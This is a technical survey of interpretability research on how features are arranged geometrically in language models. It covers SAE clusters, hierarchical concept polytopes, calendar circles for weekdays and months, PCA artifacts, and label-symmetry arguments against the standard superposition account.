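| Train a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and score it on features it has not seen | The same test with random directions | 74 standard deviations |

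Both tests use the full vectors, so they avoid the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. They rule out chance, but the large numbers do not measure the strength of the relation, because with 16,000 features even a weak relation would fall far outside the narrow range that shuffling produces. In a further check that does not depend on the lobes, Li and colleagues looked at each feature's nearest neighbours by angle and found that closer neighbours had higher phi coefficients. The relation was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12, which suggests that the network's later processing strengthens it.

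At the largest scale, they found that the variance of the whole cloud of directions along each principal component fell off roughly as a power of the component's rank. A cloud with no preferred orientation would have about the same variance along every axis, apart from the unevenness expected in a finite sample. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, so the variance along the hundredth component was about a ninth of the variance along the first in layer 12, and about a third in the other two layers.

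The decline was steeper for the SAE directions than for the activations, and Li and colleagues do not determine why. Their measure of clustering is harder to use because they define "clustering entropy" so that a higher value means more clustering, but report lower values in the middle layers, which they describe as the most strongly clustered.

### Categories, hierarchies and two kinds of polytope

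Polytopes also appear in work on real models, with a different meaning. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied concepts such as kinds of animal. Li and colleagues summarise the result as showing that categories form polytopes and hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal. The orthogonality is between the vector for a general concept and the difference that leads to a more specific one. For example, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a difference perpendicular to it, and the same goes for "fish" and "mammal". The vectors for the members of a category are the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

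Suppose the "animal" vector and the three differences all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The vectors for bird, fish and mammal then each have length √2, and any two have a dot product of 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. The three points form an equilateral triangle, as three toy features in a plane do, but the cosine between any two of those toy features is −0.5. The toy triangle is centred on the origin, whereas the animal triangle lies to one side of it because its corners all include the "animal" vector.

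The causes also differ, because toy features form a simplex when dimensions are scarce, while categories can form one without any shortage. Any three points that are not on one line form a triangle, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any modest set of vectors forms some kind of simplex. The informative parts of the result are therefore the perpendicular steps and which concepts share a parent. Swapping bird and fish would leave a regular simplex unchanged, as in the toy model, but swapping bird and Tuesday would change it because Tuesday lacks the component for "animal".

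Perpendicular steps also produce clusters inside clusters. Suppose the vectors for "robin", "sparrow" and "salmon" are each the sum of three perpendicular steps of equal length, one for animal, one for bird or fish, and one for the species. Robin and sparrow then share two steps and have a cosine of 2/3, while robin and salmon share one and have a cosine of 1/3. Overlap would increase with the number of levels two concepts share. Real steps may differ in length, so the fractions are only illustrative, but the hierarchy would produce groups of related directions even in a model with more dimensions than it needs.

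### Could the autoencoder create the clusters?

Apart from the work on parallelograms and categories, the evidence so far comes from SAE dictionaries, so some clusters may consist of near-copies of a single feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their main feature for Arabic script does not respond to the prefix "al-" (the Arabic definite article) and another Arabic feature is active in exactly those places.

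*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same problem for continuous quantities. It reports that SAEs in practice cover a curved set of activations with many local, partly redundant features instead of capturing it as a single object. In the earlier example, a model stores an angle as a cosine and a sine. If an SAE covers that circle with twelve evenly spaced entries, neighbouring entries are 30 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.87. Anyone who mistook the entries for the model's own features would see a crowded group where the model has two perpendicular directions.

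Combined features might explain the lobes in Gemma, but near-copies of a single feature cannot, because the lobes divide thousands of features by broad type of text. Suppose a model represents "the" along one direction and "physics" along a perpendicular one, each with a value of 1. An SAE can use two entries, whose values add up to 2, or one entry for "the in physics", which points halfway between the two directions and has a value of √2, about 1.41. Training penalises the sum of the values, so the combined entry has a lower penalty. A penalty on the number of active features, as in the loss function that Li and colleagues give, is also lower for the combined entry, because it is one feature instead of two.

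The entries for "the in biology" and "the in physics" would then share a component for "the", so their cosine would be 0.5 even if the model's own directions were all perpendicular. Similarly, all the entries for particular tokens in code would share a component for code, and together they could form a lobe. The overlap would still reflect meaning, since it would come from something the texts have in common, but it would not show that the model itself places distinct features close together.

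Bricken and colleagues recognised that their sparsity penalty might push the dictionary towards features for combinations, such as "the" in physics text, but they thought that the model itself probably uses such features to some extent. With separate directions for "the" and "physics", the model could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A physics verb would get the second boost even straight after "the", where it does not belong. A dedicated feature for the combination allows a sharper prediction because it can boost only the physics words that fit after "the".

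Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the design of an SAE also determines which concepts it can detect, because every design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. They tested this on toy models, on partly synthetic data made from real activations and on large natural datasets. SAEs had trouble when some concepts needed more dimensions than others, and when a flat boundary could not separate a concept from the rest.

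The SAE of Bricken and colleagues illustrates the second difficulty. Because of the ReLU, each encoder unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. If no such boundary can separate a concept's activations from the rest, the SAE must either miss the concept or cover it with several units. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs failed to recover concepts when their designs ignored these two properties, and that their own design, which allows for both, revealed previously hidden concepts. The choice of design therefore affects which concepts an SAE finds, and a cluster that appears with only one design deserves suspicion.

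A dictionary entry also need not match a single human concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat concepts as sets of data points and ask how well the set that activates a unit matches the set a person has in mind. On this view, one concept can be spread over several units, and one unit can serve several concepts. So whether a group of entries is one feature found several times or several related features depends partly on how finely a researcher divides the concepts.

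The available controls answer only part of the objection. The comparison with random directions in Gemma shows only that the dictionary is not a random set of vectors. Bricken and colleagues ran a more demanding control. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, to remove what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The resulting dictionary contained many features for single tokens, and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code. The researchers could make little sense of the second kind, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

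That experiment tested whether features could be interpreted, not how their directions were arranged. Running the Gemma tests on a dictionary from a shuffled network would test the geometry more directly. If lobes appeared there too, they would come at least partly from token co-occurrence and the SAE's training, since a shuffled network has not learned to group anything.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched its dictionary features to those of the first model by when they were active. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. Most features are therefore not accidents of one training run, although a consistent bias in the method could also produce these matches.

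### Related directions in raw embeddings

Researchers can also study the question without an SAE. Every language model has an embedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can read it directly. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) used the matrices from Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It found similar but moderately weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

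Kozlowski and colleagues started from an old finding in psychology. When people rate words on many scales, such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, the ratings correlate so strongly that three underlying dimensions account for much of the variation. Psychologists call these evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The researchers took 301 words and 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States and looked for the same scales in the embeddings. For each scale, they chose ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, rescaled the differences to the same length and averaged them. A word's score on the scale was the cosine of the angle between its vector and this average.

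The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the 28 scores. If the scores were uncorrelated, three components would account for about 11%, or perhaps 18% allowing for chance correlations in a sample of only 301 words. The first component again ran from bad to good, and the third roughly from calm to active. The second was closer to vividness than to strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other.

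Scores on two perpendicular scales can be correlated if the word vectors vary mostly along a few directions, so correlated scores do not prove that the scales' directions overlap. To test for overlap, Kozlowski and colleagues measured the angles between the 28 directions in the 12-billion-parameter model. Many pairs were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03, so the larger overlaps are well beyond chance. The overlaps also reflected the scales' meanings, in that scales with a higher correlation in the survey tended to have a higher cosine between their directions (r = 0.76).

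Angles depend on how a researcher measures them, and one earlier proposal would remove much of this overlap. In 2023, Park and colleagues applied whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening reduced the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, which they take as evidence that the overlaps accurately reflect meaning rather than noise. Most of the agreement with human ratings still remained after whitening removed the shared variation.

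They then tested whether the overlaps affect what a model does. They asked the model which of two opposites it associated more with a word, then asked again after moving the word's embedding along a different scale. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind. These side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales' directions. The effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model, and were weaker but still substantial in the larger models.

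These results did not involve an SAE, so splitting cannot explain them. But they concern scales such as kind–cruel, which are value-coding features, whereas most entries in the dictionaries record the presence of a word, topic or context. The closest counterpart for single words comes from Prieto and colleagues, who found clusters in a small autoencoder whose feature directions are its weights. However, they trained it on lists of the words in a passage, not on running text.

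## Circles and curves in real language models

Clusters show which features a model places near one another, but not how it arranges the features within a group. Most groups have no obvious arrangement to expect, but weekdays and months have an order that repeats. In the toy models, swapping features between the corners of a polytope did not change the loss. If a language model placed seven weekday directions around a circle at random, they would fall in calendar order once in 360 times, counting rotations and mirror images as the same order. For twelve months, the chance is one in about 20 million. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported both circles, in calendar order, in two language models.

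### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues let the value of a feature be a list of numbers instead of a single number. To rule out lists that merely bundle several simpler features together, they define when a feature is reducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

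1. The two parts are statistically independent.
2. The feature is a mixture. On some share of the inputs b is zero, so those points lie in a lower-dimensional slice, and the other points all lie outside it.

Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, and a dog's breed is their example of a mixture, if the model stores it as a one-hot code. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either of these ways.

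A one-hot code for weekdays has seven coordinates, with a 1 for the current day and 0 for the others. If the days are equally common, six sevenths of the points lie in the slice where the Monday coordinate is 0. Separating Monday from the points in this slice, and then doing the same for the other days, leaves seven features with one direction each. The seven points are the corners of a regular simplex, so every day is equally far from every other and the code doesn't record the order of the days. A circle stores the day as a cosine and a sine. No rotation makes these two numbers independent, and no line contains most of the points.

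Taken literally, the mixture condition would reduce even a circle if it had only seven points, since a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. Engels and colleagues accept that real data may not fit the conditions exactly, and they use two graded scores instead. The ε-mixture index is

M = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where f is the feature's value, and v and c define a narrow band across its space. The index is the largest share of points that any such band can contain. With ε = 0.1, one-hot weekdays would score 6/7, or 86%, while seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 2/7, or 29%. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero if they are independent. An irreducible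 feature should therefore have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

Neither score depends on the labels, so both would stay the same if Monday and Thursday swapped places on the circle. The scores can pick out candidate shapes, but the evidence for calendar order comes from checking the label of each point.

### The search through two dictionaries

Engels and colleagues used SAE dictionaries to search without a list of concepts. The sparsity penalty discourages a dictionary from representing a circle with two entries that span its plane, because both would have to be active on nearly every input. A large dictionary should instead spread many entries around the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring entries would have a high cosine similarity and so fall into one cluster. In a toy test, an SAE with ten entries did spread them around a circle. When the data came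 from two circles in perpendicular planes, clustering the entries recovered both almost exactly.

For real models, the method has four steps:

1. Cluster the decoder directions by cosine similarity.
2. For every token that activates an entry in the cluster, reconstruct the activation from that cluster alone, with all other entries set to zero.
3. Find the principal components of the reconstructions and plot the points on pairs of successive components.
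4. Compute the two indices for each of these planes and average them.

The second step removes everything else that the model represents at the same token, which would otherwise dominate the principal components.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the researchers divided about 25,000 entries into 1,000 clusters. They found weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a ring. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they divided 65,536 entries into about 2,700 clusters, including weekdays and months. The rings usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, which sets the radius of the ring, so the shape resembles a cone. Mistral's rings also had a region for weekends between Saturday and Sunday, and one for winter between December and January.

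These finds were rare. Engels and colleagues looked through plots of about 500 GPT-2 clusters and about 2,000 Mistral clusters, and among the Mistral clusters only weekdays and months were clearly interesting. The automatic scores narrowed the search but did not put the rings at the top. When all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters were ranked by a product of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another way of combining the scores, months fell to 105th.

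The circles do not depend entirely on the SAE. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral prompts about weekdays and projected its own activations onto the plane from the weekday cluster, the points formed a circle. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, months formed a ring in the first two components of the raw activations. The researchers then changed activations along these circles to test whether the models compute with them. They also proposed a version of superposition built from small subspaces as well as single directions.

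### Colours, dates and years

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept instead of the dictionary, and describe it as a set of values with distances between them. Hues and dates of the year form a circle, and years form a line. If every value has its own direction, and a small change in value changes the direction only slightly, the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the concept. A circular concept therefore gives a loop, possibly bent, and a linear concept gives an open curve.

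They tested this on vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into 3,072 numbers. The names of colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates from 1 January to 31 December formed another. The colour names came from a public survey, and the researchers had removed colours with low saturation or high brightness. The remaining colours differed mainly in hue, which made a loop easier to find.

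Modell and colleagues also plotted the GPT-2 years in three dimensions. The apparent ring was an open curve that bent through space. To measure the order of the years along the curve, they linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the years by the length of the shortest path from 1900. The rank correlation with chronological order was over 0.99. Mistral's weekday and month circles were also bent, with a third component that was not visible in the flat plots.

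Distances along these curves carry meaning too, under one further assumption. Suppose that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values. For vectors of length 1,

|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

where φ(z) is the direction for value z. Each small step along the curve is therefore proportional to the corresponding step in the concept, and adding up the steps gives lengths that match apart from a constant factor. This holds even if the curve bends so much that straight-line distances between far-apart points mean little.

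The dates fit this prediction well. Path length along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. The evidence for colours was weaker. The years did not fit at first, because recent years were too far apart. They fit with a correlation of 0.99 once Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The researchers chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so the fit describes the curve well but is not a successful prediction. For the two sets of text embeddings, they also had to project the data onto a few principal components before the distances fitted, and the components they left out often had clear structure too.

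### Maps and timelines

Cities and historical events have positions in space or time, but these don't form a cycle. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes to predict a latitude and longitude or a date from the activations, then tested the probes on names left out of the training data. The table gives their results for the largest model (70 billion parameters). An entity's proximity error is the share of other entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the probe was trained without any examples from the country, state, borough, century, decade or year being tested.

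| Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with the whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

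A high R² does not show that the model contains a map, because the probe could have learned the map from the coordinates the researchers trained it on. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a model might have only a separate, nearly perpendicular direction for each country. A probe could then multiply each country's direction by that country's latitude and place every city at the centre of its country.

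Leaving whole countries out of the training data tests this explanation, because a probe trained without Italian places cannot learn which latitude goes with an "in Italy" direction. The error for the world more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, and note that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across borders could produce the same result. The timelines are more convincing, because leaving out a century or a decade made little difference. Probes that used only the largest principal components also put the names in roughly the right order, which would be very unlikely if position accounted for little of the variation in the activations.

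*More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar maps from linear probes on two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. In every case latitude and longitude are value-coding features. As Engels and colleagues intend their definition, a map would count as two features that happen to appear together, while a circle of weekdays would count as a single feature.

Researchers have found more elaborate curves for numbers. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that three medium-sized models represent integers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The same paper reports that Gurnee and colleagues found a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represents the number of characters in a line of text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looked for that curve in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging the activations for each character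 count. Three principal components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the averages.

### Were researchers looking only for circles?

Engels and colleagues had reasons to expect circles. Earlier work had found them in small networks trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), and the team's own toy data consisted of circles. They scored only two-dimensional planes and judged the plots by eye, so a sphere, a tree or a shape in five dimensions could easily have looked like a shapeless cloud. They give this as one possible reason they found so few features. They also suggest that their clustering may have been too weak, that they may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features, or that few features of this kind may exist.

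Bhalla, Fel and colleagues take a very different view in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, calling curved structures "ubiquitous". They chose concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and colour, and wrote sentence templates in which little else changed. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the principal components showed smooth curves and surfaces. Colours, for instance, formed a bowl, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. They also cite earlier work that found other shapes, including a polar coordinate system for the grammatical relations between words, and graphs that a model learns from patterns in its prompt.

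The two results conflict less than they seem to. If a researcher varies one quantity and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, that quantity will account for most of the variance in the activations, and any smooth dependence on it will appear as a curve. Engels and colleagues instead started from all the clusters in a dictionary, most of which have no natural order. One of their high-scoring GPT-2 clusters, for example, consists of uses of the word "such". A fair rate would be the share of ordered concepts that form curves, but neither study gives that number. The evidence supports curves for many ordered concepts but does not show that most of a model's features belong to one.

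### Waves that PCA produces from any smooth sequence

PCA can also make an open sequence look like a cycle. If points lie along a sequence at positions t from 0 to 1, and their similarity falls steadily with distance along it, their first three principal components are typically close to cos πt, cos 2πt and cos 3πt, apart from scale. Plotting the second component against the first gives the parabola y = 2x² − 1, which can look like part of a ring.

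A long random walk in a high-dimensional space behaves this way. Its only structure is that successive points are close together, yet its first three principal components follow these waves and account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

Neuroscientists have often met this problem. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, six simulated neurons with identical bell-shaped responses, shifted at random in time, produce a "horseshoe" in the first two components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains why. Shifting a signal z(t) by a small amount τ adds approximately τz′(t) to it, so the derivative appears as a separate component even though there is only one signal. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, conclude from a study by Shinn that the most intuitive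 reading of such a plot can be wrong.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the waves for word vectors whose Gram matrix depends on distances between the concepts, and in that case they describe the matrix correctly. But it is a mistake to infer a cycle from the waves or to give each one a separate meaning, and several checks can prevent this.

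One check is to compare the two components that form the supposed circle. In a true cycle with evenly spaced points, they are cos 2πt and sin 2πt, which have the same frequency and variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, says that in what Shinn calls phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, in the networks it examines, two components with the same frequency draw a circle, while two with different frequencies draw a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. Even a cyclic task does not guarantee a circle, since *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found lines and Lissajous-like curves in many networks trained on modular addition.

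Another way to check whether the months form a closed loop is to measure the distance from December to January, which should be about the same as the distance from January to February. This comparison should use the full vectors, since a projection can bring distant points together. Modell and colleagues ran a similar test on dates. They counted 31 December and 1 January as one day apart, so an open curve would have fit poorly. Their test used projected data, but it is better evidence for a closed loop than any of the plots. The years, by contrast, formed a ring that opened when the researchers added a dimension. Mistral's winter tokens are weaker evidence than they appear, because a word related to both December and January would land between them in any linear projection.

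The share of the variance in the plane of the circle also matters, because PCA can show a perfect circle even when that share is small. Suppose twelve month vectors have length 1, with a dot product of 0.1 between neighbouring months and 0 between all others. PCA places them on a perfect circle in calendar order, but the plane of the circle contains only 22% of the variance. If all twelve vectors were perpendicular, any two principal components would contain 18%. The order in the plot is therefore real, but the months are nearly as separate as in a one-hot code.

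By these standards, weekdays and months are stronger cases than the GPT-2 years. Engels and colleagues describe the weekdays as lying at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon, and an open sequence would not normally be spaced so evenly. The points also bend in the third component, so the flat circles are only part of the shape.

### How an SAE divides up a curve

Engels and colleagues expected an SAE to surround a circle with many entries. Bhalla and colleagues worked out the alternatives and tested which of them occurs. They distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved structure:

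| Name | Entries used | Effect on a circle of weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The same few entries for every point | A few entries act as coordinates for the whole circle |
| Shattering | Different entries for different regions, with almost no overlap | One entry for each day or part of the circle |
| Dilution | Many entries with overlapping regions, and no small group that is enough | Several entries respond to Tuesday, and some of them also to Monday or Wednesday |

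They first trained SAEs on artificial data that contained circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and four other kinds of shape. The result depended on how many entries the SAE could use at once. A small number led to shattering, a moderate number to compact capture and a large number to dilution.

They trained SAEs of five designs for Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then reconstructed each curve from a growing number of entries, each time adding the one that helped most. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions that the curve occupied, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that indicated the decade, so a single entry of this kind does not reveal a timeline.

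*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* is a plain-language account of the same research by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, and gives an example with temperature. One entry, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", responds at one end of the curve, and another, about extreme heat, responds at the other end. Someone reading the labels would see two weather topics and miss that the entries cover two regions of the same scale.

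Dilution also affects the search for shapes. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used, can miss entries that belong together, because the coordinates of a compactly captured plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active at the same time. They recorded each entry i as sᵢ = +1 when active and −1 when inactive, and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

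p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The term hᵢ accounts for how often an entry is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between two entries, controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, as the entries for Monday and Tuesday would in a shattered circle. A strong coupling of either sign can therefore indicate that two entries belong to the same structure.

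These couplings clearly separated colours, weekdays and temperature in a comparison where the cosine similarity of the decoder directions did not. The test was small, with only three entries for each concept, and cosine similarity did find the weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral. Applied to a whole dictionary, the couplings recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a structure for degrees of measurement error in scientific text that the researchers had not been looking for. Engels and colleagues' low hit rate may therefore be partly due to their clustering method. Bhalla and colleagues regard their own method as a workaround too, since many entries respond to more than one thing and blur the pattern of couplings.

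A ring of weekday entries in a dictionary is also ambiguous. The model may have a separate direction for each day, with those directions overlapping, or it may have only two perpendicular directions that together store an angle, as in the earlier example. There is a ring of features for the standard account to explain only in the first case.

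## Why the polytope account does not predict clusters or ordered circles

Suppose a language model has a separate direction for each day of the week, and the seven directions form a ring in calendar order. The standard account allows for such a ring, since toy models produce triangles and pentagons, but it does not explain the order. It also does not explain why related features would lie close together in a space with thousands of dimensions.

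### Swapping the labels

For equally important features, the toy network's loss, as Shi and colleagues write it, is the average over inputs f of

|f − ReLU(WᵀWf + b)|²

Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a list in a different order. Replacing W with WP and b with Pᵀb keeps the same set of directions but assigns them to different features. The error on an input f becomes

|f − ReLU(PᵀWᵀWPf + Pᵀb)|² = |Pf − ReLU(WᵀWPf + b)|²

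because the ReLU treats every entry alike, and reordering the entries of a vector does not change its length. The right-hand side is the error that the original network makes on the reordered input Pf. If Pf is as likely as f for every reordering, the two networks have the same average loss. Independent features with the same distribution of values meet this condition.

The symmetry extends to training. Toy networks start from random weights, drawn in the same way for every feature, and relabelling the starting weights relabels the result. Every assignment of features to corners should therefore be equally likely. A ring of n features has (n − 1)!/2 distinct orders, which is 360 for the weekdays and 19,958,400 for the months, so a model would put both in calendar order by chance about once in 7 billion times. Engels and colleagues found their rings by searching some 2,500 clusters, but a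 search of that size would be very unlikely to find even the ring of months by chance.

The same reasoning applies to groups. If 400 such features form 200 antipodal pairs, each feature is equally likely to be paired with any of the other 399, whatever the features mean.

Real words differ in frequency, but this would not produce calendar order either. As long as the features are independent, the loss depends only on each feature's distribution of values and its importance, so two features that match in both can still be swapped without changing the loss. The arrangement could therefore sort words by how common they are, but not by their position in the year.

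Even strong dependence between features may not be enough to produce an order. Suppose every text mentions exactly one day of the week, and all seven are equally common. Each day excludes the other six, but swapping the days around leaves their probabilities unchanged, so no order gives a lower loss than another. For an order to emerge, Monday and Tuesday have to be related differently from Monday and Thursday in the data or the task.

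### Networks trained from different random starts

If the argument is right, networks that differ only in their random starting weights should differ in which position each feature takes, unless the data break the symmetry. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, while studying why small changes to an input can make a classifier fail.

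Stevinson and colleagues' toy classifier receives a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. Each number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the list into a few dimensions, where each class has a direction. The researchers trained ten networks in each setting, computed the cosine between every pair of class directions, and correlated these cosines for each of the 45 pairs of networks. Rotating a network's directions does not change their cosines, and the cosines are matched by class label, so a correlation near 1 means that two networks have the same classes in the same relative positions.

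The researchers generated the inputs in three ways. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each input for one class was always active together with an input for a partner class. In the third, they drew a random angle φ for each example and made the inputs for class k, out of K classes, active with probability p + A cos(φ + 2πk/K), where p and A are constants. Classes with neighbouring numbers were therefore often active together, with the last class counted as a neighbour of the first.

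| Size of network | Independent inputs | Inputs linked in pairs | Inputs linked around a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The geometry differed greatly from one network to the next when the inputs were independent. A cyclic pattern in the inputs made the geometry nearly the same in every network and fixed the order of the classes.

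Perfect symmetry would give an average of zero in the column for independent inputs. The scores of 0.17 in the two larger networks are clearly higher, since they varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between pairs of networks. Stevinson and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps some detail of the task makes the classes unequal. For instance, an input with no evidence has no correct class, and always assigning it to the same class would break the symmetry.

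The experiment shows that correlations can determine which label goes where, but not that they bring related features together. In fact, the researchers' explanation is that classes often active together settle where they interfere with each other least.

Related classes did end up close together in the image classifiers that the team trained next, which had a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten kinds of object, the cosines between class directions had a correlation of 0.99 across random starts, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The researchers suggest that classes lie close together when the network tends to confuse them. To test this, they repeated the experiment with a network already trained on 14 million other images. Its accuracy was close to 100%, its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied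 at random from one start to the next. Once the network no longer confused the classes, they were interchangeable, like the features of a toy model, and their arrangement no longer reflected their meaning.

### How much overlap does a lack of room force?

The standard account also has trouble with the size of the overlaps between related features. On that account, directions overlap because there are too many of them for the space. The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues discuss, gives a minimum for the largest overlap among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

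max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

Mistral 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the dictionary that Engels and colleagues trained for it has 65,536 directions, so the bound is 0.015. More directions would raise it, but never above 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Yet the linked pairs of directions in the weekday and month clusters had cosines of at least 0.5, more than thirty times the bound.

A set of directions may not be able to reach this lower bound, but even random directions come fairly close. With 65,536 of them, the largest of the 2.1 billion overlaps would be about 0.1. If overlaps of up to 0.2 were acceptable, the model would have room for at least 10¹⁷ directions. The lower bound reaches 0.5 only when a very large number of features share about four dimensions.

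One objection is that the relevant m for a language model could be well below 4,096, because a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions and found that as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. But those classifiers had only ten classes to tell apart. If a language model crowded its features into a few dimensions and left the others nearly empty, a shortage of dimensions could not explain why.

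The other objection is that some dictionary entries may be near-copies of the same feature, which would inflate the cosines. This objection doesn't apply to the overlaps that Kozlowski and colleagues measured in raw embeddings. Those overlaps were smaller, mostly 0.1 to 0.3 among the clearly overlapping scales, but still well above what a lack of room requires.

A lack of room does set a minimum for the total overlap. The squared overlaps among d directions in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice, or an average of 15 per direction in the Mistral example. If the model spread this total evenly, each direction would have an overlap of about 0.015 with every other. But the model could also divide its space into 2,048 perpendicular planes and put a ring of 32 evenly spaced directions in each. Every direction would still have a total of 15, but neighbours in a ring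 would have a cosine of 0.98. The minimum total therefore allows both hardly any overlap between any two features and tightly packed rings. For rare features, the toy network's loss would be lower for the even spread, because a small negative bias can filter out an overlap of 0.015 but not one of 0.98.

### Three versions of the standard account

How much of the standard account these findings refute depends on what that account claims. Jake Mendel addressed this question in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The post was part of the discussion that followed an early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues.

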